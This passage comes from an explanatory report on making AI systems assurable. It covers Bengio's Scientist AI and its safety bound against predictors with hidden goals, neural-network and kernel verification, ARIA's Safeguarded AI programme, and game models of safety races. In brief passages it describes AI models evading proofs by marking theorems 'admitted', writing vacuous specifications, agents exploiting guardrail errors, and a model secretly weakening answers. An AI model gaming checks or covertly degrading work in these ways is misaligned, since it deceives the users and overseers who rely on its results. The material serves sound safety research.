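The second part of the design is a training rule that nothing may reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Consider a traffic forecaster whose developer publishes its forecasts and rewards it when they come true. It could score well by predicting jams that its own warnings cause, or by steering drivers into whatever pattern is easiest to predict. Scientist AI instead learns from a fixed set of past data. Developers must not even choose between versions based on how well each performed in use. They can, however, add the observed results to the training data for a later model, as ordinary records.

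The rule excludes reinforcement learning aimed at real-world results, but it still allows the predictor to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

Bengio and colleagues turn the rule into a mathematical symmetry. If two futures are equally likely and differ only in their labels, swapping the labels should not change how training treats a predictor. They illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to the predictor's forecast of its next move. A predictor that steered the marker towards +5 would push it right from both +3 and −3. The symmetry rules this out, because any push to the right at +3 requires an equal push to the left at −3. But it allows a predictor that pushes the marker towards zero from both sides. The protection therefore works only if the harmful outcome has an equally likely mirror image.

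### The guardrail and the code that acts

Separate code handles everything the predictor does not, such as searching a database or calling a tool, and must follow explicit rules that people can audit. Before releasing an answer, this code uses the predictor to estimate the probability *p* of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The code withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), between the two cases reaches a threshold.

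With a threshold of 0.5 on the rise in log-odds, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, a rise of 0.69. It would release one that raised the probability from 10% to 15%, a rise of 0.46, even though the added risk is fifty times larger. Designers would therefore need a lower threshold or an additional limit where the probability of harm is already high.

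The guardrail also relies on the assumption that giving no answer is the cautious choice. That assumption is wrong when somebody needs urgent medical advice, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases require a separate analysis.

### What the safety bound says

The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm over the whole deployment, compared with giving no answers, by more than a chosen limit.

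Imagine sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, meaning the probabilities that perfect reasoning would derive from the data. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's numbers are random. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

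P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common there, then the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million, whichever bands training reaches. The proof takes only a few lines. Showing that these two quantities, *C* and *R*, are small is harder, and the paper gives arguments for this but no measurements.

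The argument about *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users, or 10,000 messages, to let the chatbot seriously harm them all. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

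The paper calls this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small only because it treats the errors as independent, an assumption that failed when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program. A single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise gradual manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors at once, and the fraction might then be close to 1%. The paper accepts that such a systematic error would be dangerous, but argues that it should be rare and that training would not favour it.

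The argument about *C* is that training has no information about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on *C* rather than proving it.

Nobody can calculate either number directly. Researchers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors in a band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. The most important bands are also the hardest to sample, because a network with random parameters is almost never an accurate predictor.

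The paper also has a simpler result that does not require the condition on *C*. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal answers, so the system becomes as safe as those answers would be behind the guardrail. This gives no guarantee at any particular stage of training, and it assumes that the ideal answers are safe enough. They might not be, because small risks can accumulate. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the effects added up, the odds would rise about 150-fold.

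### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues leave deliberate misuse out of its scope, so an honest predictor could still help somebody plan an attack. They also leave out errors caused by too little data or computing power. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even the ideal answers will not reflect it, and the theorem measures danger by those answers rather than by what actually happens.

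The proof also does not cover prompt injection and other hostile queries, systems of several predictors, training data chosen to cause harm, or agents built on the predictor. Recording untrusted text as somebody's statement may help against hostile queries. The paper leaves partly open whether a network might have knowledge that it cannot express in words and that its explanations would therefore not reveal.

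Because of these exclusions, a hospital that wanted to use Scientist AI for diagnosis would worry mostly about unintended errors, and would need the usual evidence from testing about them.

### Whether accuracy and safety trade off

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". In a narrow sense, this follows from the design. The training target is the set of ideal answers, and deceiving the guardrail means departing from them, so training penalises both inaccuracy and deception.

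However, the theorem gives the same bound for every band, whether the predictors in it are good or bad, so it does not show that a more accurate predictor is safer. Only the simpler result about unlimited computation connects greater accuracy to greater safety, and it assumes that the ideal answers are safe.

A developer also cares about more than accuracy in this sense, and the design has several costs:

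- The guardrail withholds some answers, and a stricter threshold withholds more, including useful ones.
- Developers give up reinforcement learning on real-world results, which is the natural way to improve a system at getting things done.
- The guarantee requires training from scratch on the new kind of data, because a predictor that started as an ordinary language model would already have learned by imitation.
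- Averaging over the Explainer's hypotheses takes extra computation for each question.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor could in principle be as capable as an ordinary model, because their data retain everything an ordinary model learns from. They describe this as a requirement for a working system and have not tested it. Branwen's argument about learning suggests that the predictor might be less capable because it could not learn by trying to achieve things in the world. The design lets it gather information only to improve its predictions, though it could still run useful experiments to do so.

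### When a forecast changes what happens

Advice can steer people even if the adviser has no goals. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail. Scientist AI deals with this by treating the release of a forecast as an event with effects. The forecast should still be correct after people have heard it.

When announcing a forecast affects the outcome, more than one forecast may be accurate. For example, a bank might have a 2% chance of failing if the system announces 2%, and a 90% chance if it announces 90%. Choosing between these forecasts therefore changes the bank's chance of failing. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to code outside the predictor, which could pick the forecast with the lower risk of harm. The system as a whole still influences events, but it does so through a written rule that others can inspect. This answers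 the worry about hidden steering but leaves open who should write the rule.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Anyone with a good predictor can build an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then carrying out the action with the highest probability. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Wiblin recalled that critics had raised this as an objection to Bengio's plan. Bengio now intends to build agents this way because there is demand for them. The first planned use of the predictor is more modest. It would check the actions of existing agents and block any action it predicts would cause harm.

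Both uses are more likely than ordinary questions to expose the predictor's errors. An agent that searches thousands of actions for the best score will tend to find those the predictor misjudges. Bengio compares this to a jailbreak, and it resembles the earlier problem of a component that resubmits unsafe proposals until a gate wrongly approves one. Bengio replies that the predictor will also estimate how reliable its answer is, so the system can reject questions it cannot answer reliably. That helps only if the estimate is sound for the unusual actions the search finds.

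Bengio also says that similar mathematics can extend the guarantee to agents, but the July paper does not include that extension. Its argument depends on harm requiring many coordinated errors, and an agent with access to a production database might cause harm with a single error.

### What exists so far

Critics also say Scientist AI may come too late, because the leading models are improving fast and are expensive to match. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped for hundreds of millions with government support. Building a model to rival the largest would cost billions of dollars. Bengio replies that the design can reuse existing network architectures, training techniques and raw text, and that the stakes justify trying several approaches even without a guarantee of success. When Wiblin asked why AI companies had not adopted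 a method that might make their models more capable, Bengio said he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to what they already do.

In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three papers and no released model. Two present the case for Scientist AI, and the third tests whether existing language models can detect changes to their own internal activity. The July paper suggests training an ordinary language model further with the new data and objective, which would be cheaper than training from scratch, to test whether it becomes more honest without losing accuracy. A good result would be evidence for the approach, but the safety argument would not cover that model.

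## Making proof cheaper instead of giving up capability

In all the designs described so far, engineers give something up because they cannot verify the most capable component. In the braking example, the weaker fallback forced the car to slow down sooner, so a team that could verify a better fallback would lose less speed. If proofs took much less work, developers could keep more capability without losing assurance.

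### The price of the seL4 proof

An operating-system kernel is the core program that controls a computer's memory, devices and running programs. The best-known verified kernel is seL4. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and a proof of roughly 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

The seL4 team reported in a 2009 paper that the proof took about 20 person-years, including work on general tools and libraries. At 220 working days a year, that is about half a day for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years.

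At the same rate, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years. Engineers therefore kept the programs they verified small and moved other functions into separate programs. seL4 is a microkernel, so file systems and most device drivers run as separate programs that the proof does not cover.

### How large a neural network anyone can verify

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of small neural networks that generate turning advice for an aircraft to avoid a collision. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One property was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took days, and others did not finish.

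The difficulty is that each neuron has two modes. It passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero if it isn't, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid examining most of these by calculating bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let a network compute

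*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂, *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and then *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂.

Both *y*₁ and *y*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so a method that treats them as independent can only bound *z* between −4 and 4. But *z* equals 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. If the specification is that *z* stays below 3, the crude method cannot prove it, even though it is true. A better method tracks how every value depends on the inputs, which takes more memory. If its bounds are still too loose, the verifier picks a neuron, treats its two modes as separate cases and calculates new bounds for each. Each split can double the number of cases.

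By 2026 the aircraft networks had become easy to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 questions about them, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The largest network whose size the organisers list is VGG-16, an image classifier. It has 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an aircraft network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties that the competition set for VGG-16. Each property states that small changes to a particular picture cannot change how the network classifies it. Some allow changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 colour values.

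The growth in size overstates the progress, because the aircraft properties cover whole ranges of positions and speeds, whereas each picture needs its own proof. Language models also use a different architecture, the transformer, whose calculations are harder to bound. One of the competition's benchmarks uses two image-classifying transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of its 200 properties. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, leaving few that could reveal a false report of success. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

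Frontier companies rarely publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

Memory is one obstacle to closing this gap. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion parameters by dividing the work between two graphics processors. But the network had only one hidden layer, and the same method gave much looser bounds on deeper networks.

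Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this has its own drawback for assurance. The table shows two image classifiers from the competition. Their developer trained both to give the same answer when every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255.

| Network | Pictures classified correctly | Correct and proved robust | No result within 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
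| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network is more accurate and may be just as robust, but the verifier can prove less about it. If every case the verifier left unresolved turned out to be robust, the wider network would score 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network. A developer who needs the proof today would still have to choose the less accurate network.

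For a large language model, verifiers can check only much narrower properties. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for the probability that a model's answer to one prompt passes a fixed check, such as containing no private data. Its program explores the possible answers piece by piece, starting with the most probable. Suppose the passing answers it has found have a total probability of 70%, and the failing ones 5%. The remaining 25% is unexplored, so the chance of passing lies between 70% and 95%. If the developer requires 99%, the model already falls short on this prompt. To show that the model meets the requirement on a prompt, the program would have to find passing answers with a total probability of at least 99%, which is hard when answers are long.

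Wadhwa and colleagues used this method on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The bounds are mathematically exact, but they are only as good as the check. Each bound also covers only one prompt, and users can write more prompts than anyone could verify.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, who included Bengio, proposed a design in which the AI has to earn permission with a proof. It has three parts:

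- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect their surroundings.
- A specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier accepts an output only with a proof that it meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit.

Suppose an AI designs software to balance an electricity grid. The world model would describe the power stations, the lines and the demand, with ranges for weather and faults. The specification might require the chance of a blackout to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. The AI would have to supply a proof that the software meets the specification, and the operator would install the software only after a separate program had checked the proof.

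This resembles a Simplex gate, except that engineers don't have to work out the recoverable set themselves. The AI finds the proof, and it can also help people write the world model. The design relies on proofs usually being much easier to check than to find. For example, a suitable Lyapunov function for a complicated machine may be very hard to find, but once someone proposes one, a small trusted program may be able to confirm that it works. A more capable AI could find more proofs, so capability and assurance could increase together.

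### How Britain's programme changed

Dalrymple set out to build such a system at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The £59 million programme, called Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 and is due to end in 2027. It was meant to show that frontier AI could do valuable work behind a mathematical gatekeeper, and so to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only this way. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine-learning skills the design required.

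In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that phase shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models were all more capable than expected, so ordinary progress would probably soon supply most of the skills the £18 million was meant to buy. Dalrymple had also come to think that ARIA would probably select no team. The programme would instead build a broader toolkit for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall, because power grids and water systems now use the internet to send data that once travelled on dedicated wires.

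ARIA later also dropped a planned second phase of work on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, those projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. The projects were based on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that recent progress had proved this wrong.

Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director. Her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons for the change of plan. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to the toolkit. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann points out that verified software has already worked in that field. In HACMS, an American military research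 programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks each system.

The new aim is more achievable but provides less assurance about AI itself. A verified firewall can help keep out an attacker who uses AI, but it does not show that an AI system behind the firewall will stay within its limits. Verified software could still help indirectly, because the gate around an LLM agent is also software, and a gate that restricts an agent to one folder relies on the operating system to enforce the restriction.

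### Deploying the program instead of the model

When proofs take less work, it also becomes practical to keep the powerful model out of the deployed system. The model writes a small program and a proof that the program meets its specification. Once a proof checker confirms the proof, the developer deploys only the program.

A company could use this method to pay its invoices by having a model write a program that pays an invoice only if the amount and account match an approved order. The program would replace an LLM agent that decides on each payment. An attacker could not steer the program with instructions hidden in an invoice, because the program does not interpret them. But if a supplier wrote to explain that a price had changed, the program could not interpret the letter either and would have to pass the invoice to a person.

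*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a conference of AI researchers, therefore calls this approach a form of capability reduction. The developer can use the strongest available model to write the program, but the finished program handles only the cases the model built into it. This limit matters little for a job with precise rules, such as controlling a pump or checking permissions, but it is a large loss for an assistant that answers open-ended questions, since nobody knows how to write a small program that does this well.

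A proof accepted by a correct checker is valid whichever model wrote it. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) makes this point about its own system, in which a language model proposes intermediate steps and the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects them. A dishonest model could still waste the developer's money.

### What AI-written proofs cost now

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) provides the best evidence on cost. The two MIT researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, in 102 days. The subscriptions cost under $3,000, not counting rented cloud machines.

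| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 23 | 240 |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days for two researchers |
| Human effort per line of code | About 4 hours | About 15 minutes, if both worked full time |

The proof of xv6 is ten times as long for each line of code, but this hardly matters, because Rocq checks it and nobody has to read it. The comparison of effort is rough, because the seL4 team had to develop many of its own tools, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on years of later research. However, their proof covers a kernel that runs on several processor cores at once, down to the individual steps of each machine instruction. They also did much of the thinking, including designing the overall approach, and their instructions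 to the AI were about three times as long as their paper.

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. The final theorem limits what the system can print on the screen. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem also covers a sandbox for unverified programs. A program in the sandbox can print anything, but it cannot corrupt the kernel or change any files except those it has already been given. A gate around an LLM agent needs this kind of protection. But the proof does not rule out data leaks between programs, so a designer could not yet rely on it to keep secrets.

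AI is also getting better at individual proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 all 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run in parallel. The model proved every one, using up to 30 attempts per lemma and the proof checker's error messages. Most earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in generally easier tests. However, experts had already stated and proved the Iris lemmas, and the model may have seen some of those proofs in training.

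Writing a whole verified program is harder, because the model must also organise the code and identify the lemmas it needs. *Vero* (2026) tested this with 43 projects, each of which required both the code and the proofs. The best AI agent fully solved 27 of them, and 10 were not fully solved by any agent. The benchmark mostly leaves out programs whose parts run at the same time, so this result covers the easier kinds of software.

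The fees for using a model can be low. *Automated Lemma Discovery* reports average fees per statement to be proved of $0.12 to $0.17 for preparing helpful lemmas and $0.36 to $1.03 for the proof itself, depending on the benchmark. A large program can have thousands of such statements, but engineers' time would usually cost far more.

AI can also write verification tools. Two developers used Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 neural-network verification competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track without an incorrect answer. α,β-CROWN, which took years of research, settled 3,164. But eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. The competition does not require a tool that reports that a property holds to supply a proof that a separate checker can confirm, although the organisers hope it eventually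 will.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification itself can be wrong. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines this kind of failure in AI-written code, which can pass verification because its specification is empty or trivial. The risk is greatest when the same model writes both the program and the specification.

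A model can also avoid doing the proof. Rocq lets users mark a theorem as "admitted", meaning that they will prove it later, or add the conclusion they want as an assumption. Kan and colleagues used ordinary code to block both tricks and to check that the model had not deleted or altered any of the lemmas.

Even a good specification can rest on a wrong description of the world, as Jäger and colleagues found when their real delivery robot strayed much further than the proof allowed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official mathematical description of their processor and found a bug in it. If they had missed it, their theorem would not have applied to the real processor.

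Ammann accepts that people still have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people examine them, for example by showing surprising cases that a specification would allow. Even so, people have much less to check. Someone who wants to rely on xv6 has to study the final theorem, the description of the hardware and the proof checker, but not the 1.6 million lines of proof. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect human checking to become the main limit on the use of AI, because the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it. Proof checkers reduce the human checking needed wherever people can state precisely what counts as a correct result.

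Proofs and tests both depend on assumptions about the world, so imperfect assumptions are no reason to prefer testing alone. A proof's value depends on how well people understand the system's surroundings. Engineers designed processors and network protocols to follow written rules, so a mathematical description of them can be nearly exact. A model of an electricity grid is less exact, and nobody has a model that could predict how a chatbot's advice will affect the people who read it. Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check scientific models with uncertain causes for consistency instead of correctness.

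The revised programme also includes monitors that compare what happens with what the world model allows. Such a monitor could warn a grid operator that the proof no longer applies. Even a controller with a proof may therefore need a safe fallback for the operator to switch to.

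## What the less capable design costs a developer with competitors

No proof yet covers a whole large language model, so a developer who wants strong assurance today usually has to give up some performance. A developer with competitors may lose customers to a company that skipped the precautions, and those customers end up with the riskier system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with misuse, where an attacker can switch to another developer's AI if only one developer adds safeguards.

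### The parts of the assurance cost

Researchers have measured lost task success and computing cost much better than delay and lost customers.

| Part of the cost | Example | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Lost task success | GPT-5.5 completed 73.2% of tasks with CaMeL in each agent and 86.6% without it | Measured on benchmarks |
| Computing | Agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens in *The Verifier Tax* | Measured on benchmarks |
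| Delay | Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks | The planned length, but only model estimates of the effect |
| Lost customers | Users objected when Fable 5 secretly weakened some answers | No published figure |

How many sales a developer loses because of a lower benchmark score depends on the customer. One who can easily retry a failed task may hardly notice a drop from 87% to 73%. Another may buy only the best agent on the market, so a developer whose agent is slightly worse loses the sale. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports anger among AI researchers about Fable 5 but does not say whether anybody stopped paying for it.

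Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind add that monitoring an AI system can also reduce privacy, availability and simplicity. They suggest limiting the compute used by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flags. Suppose the light check uses 1% as much compute as the action it examines, the heavier one uses as much as the action itself, and the light check flags 5% of actions. Together the checks add 6% to the compute used, whereas running the heavier check on every action would double it. The saving is worthwhile only if the light check rarely misses a dangerous action.

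### DeepMind's advice on safer designs

Shah and colleagues advise developers to measure the trade-off between safety and performance for each design choice, in conditions as close as possible to real use. They recommend then trying to expand the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that cannot improve on either safety or performance without getting worse on the other.

Suppose a company can choose between three agents:

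| Agent | Tasks completed out of 10,000 | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 10 |
| B | 8,000 | 1 |
| C | 7,500 | 5 |

The company can rule out C, because B completes more tasks and has fewer accidents. If each completed task earns £1, B is a better choice than A once an accident costs more than £111, because B earns £1,000 less but has nine fewer accidents. If engineers improve B so that it completes 8,800 tasks with the same number of accidents, that threshold falls to £22. Improving the performance of a safe design can therefore lead a company to adopt it, even if the company's attitude to risk stays the same.

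Some designs make a model both more capable and easier to assure. Shah and colleagues give the example of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Writing it out makes them better at hard problems and gives people something to inspect, although inspection helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

Other choices involve a real sacrifice. An agent that asks for approval before every important step keeps its user in control but may interrupt more often than the user wants. Training that limits how widely a model searches for solutions can stop it from finding ways to cheat, but also from finding good solutions nobody had thought of.

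This advice helps a developer decide how much a safer design is worth to it, but not what to do when a rival chooses the riskier one. Shah and colleagues leave such problems to governance. They note that restraint by some developers may achieve little if a careless one races ahead.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

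A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose that there are *n* teams, that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all choose the same *s*. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so it gains *des*/μ. But it also makes its own victory less safe, which costs it *d*/*n*, since it wins one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

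*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and it is 80%. If the two teams dislike each other half as much (*e* = 0.5), both choose full safety.

The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In that case, a leader who is ahead of the second team by Δ chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose more safety than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, *s* is 0.1 and the probability of disaster is 90%.

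The table gives the average probability of disaster for two teams.

| What the teams know | μ = 2, *e* = 1 | μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in the first.

In the model, every precaution slows a team down, so no design can improve both safety and performance. There is also only one race, with one winner and no government, and the teams can't make agreements.

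### A game with two developers

A smaller example makes it easier to see what would change a developer's choice. Two developers each choose a capable design or an assured one. If only one chooses the capable design, it leads the market and gets 10, while the other gets nothing. If both choose the same design, they get 5 each. Each capable design has a 10% chance of causing an accident and each assured one has a 1% chance, independently. Both developers lose 20 from any accident, perhaps because the public stops trusting AI or the government bans it.

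If both developers choose the assured design, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, so each expects a payoff of 5 − 0.4 = 4.6. If both choose the capable design, the chance is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and each expects 5 − 3.8 = 1.2. If they choose different designs, the chance is about 10.9%, and each has an expected accident loss of 2.2.

| A developer's own choice | Payoff if the rival chooses assured | Payoff if the rival chooses capable |
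|---|---|---|
| Assured | 4.6 | −2.2 |
| Capable | 7.8 | 1.2 |

A developer does better with the capable design whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose it and get 1.2 each, when they could have had 4.6 each if both had chosen the less capable one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave both players worse off.

A developer gains 3.2 by switching to the capable design if its rival has the assured design, and 3.4 if its rival has the capable one. A penalty above about 3.4 on the capable design would make the assured design the better choice in both cases. With a penalty between 3.2 and 3.4, each developer prefers to match the other, so both might settle on the assured design or both on the capable one.

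The penalty could be liability for accidents. If a developer had to pay damages whenever its own design caused an accident, one using the capable design would pay nine percentage points more often, so damages of about 38 per accident would have the same effect as a penalty of 3.4. But 38 is nearly four times what the leader earns, so damages that large might not deter a company that would go bankrupt before it could pay them.

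Better engineering could also reverse the choice. Suppose the assured design sometimes beats the capable one, because customers like it or because it has improved. If it wins more than about 34% of the time, its developer expects to earn more than 3.4 from those wins, and no penalty is needed. The assured design therefore has to be competitive, but it can still lose to the capable one more often than it wins.

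These thresholds depend on invented payoffs. With an accident cost of 62 instead of 20, both developers would choose the assured design without a penalty. The game also counts only harm to the two developers, so the loss to society from two capable designs could be far greater than the table shows.

### When safety research encourages risk

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues developed the safety-performance tradeoff model, in which each developer spends resources on both safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but makes a given level of safety harder to achieve. In the model, when research reduces the resources needed for safety, developers may respond by pushing performance further, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. The risk can then fall by less than expected, and under some conditions it can rise.

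The two-developer game can produce the same effect. Suppose the capable design initially has a 30% chance of an accident. If both developers use the assured design, neither wants to switch, because switching would reduce its payoff from 4.6 to 3.9. Researchers then cut the capable design's risk to 10%. Switching now raises a developer's payoff, so both switch, and the chance that at least one of them has an accident rises from 2% to 19%.

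However, the same research would help if both developers had been using the capable design from the start. At a 30% risk they could be stuck with it, since a developer who switched to the assured design alone would lose the market and still face the rival's accidents. The research would then reduce the chance of an accident from 51% to 19%. Making the assured design more capable instead reduces the incentive to abandon it. Making proofs easier to produce can do that when it lets engineers verify a better controller.

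### When the cost falls away

A developer loses less by choosing an assured design when customers can't buy the unassured alternative, because the fair comparison is then with having no product. For example, a neural network usually cannot meet the verification standards for conventional flight software, so a company that wants one to fly an aircraft may need a gate and a verified fallback to be allowed to sell it.

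Buyers may also demand assurance even when no regulator requires it. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI products produced results people could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. As agents take on longer tasks, the ability to check results becomes scarce, so they expect companies to compete on verifying results and insuring customers against failures. An insurer covering an agent's mistakes would have a reason to charge less for a design with better evidence that it is reliable.

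They also warn that the market may not reach this outcome by itself. When checking costs too much, a company can profit by deploying an unverified system while other people bear most of the risk. They recommend liability rules that make the company pay for rare but serious harm, which the penalty in the game represents. Their model is theoretical, so it shows how such incentives could work but not how strong they are.

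A restriction can raise output if it replaces a precaution that slows work more. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most requests for approval, submit about 25% more code changes. Customers who chose auto mode may have differed in other ways, so the classifier may not account for the whole increase.

Safety can also attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic, which Amodei runs, adopts a responsible practice and rivals copy it to compete for the same people. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party and gives no figures. Amodei also says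 that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, so these benefits have not fully made up for its losses.

The disadvantage shrinks if rivals accept the same limits. In the game, an agreement to use the assured design raises both payoffs from 1.2 to 4.6, but each developer could gain a further 3.2 by secretly breaking it. If they compete repeatedly, and each would respond to a breach by using the capable design from then on, each does better by keeping the agreement as long as there is always at least a 49% chance of another round. This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing.

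### Proposals for shared limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their progress using perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, which here is 2.08. A lower value of either measure means better predictions.

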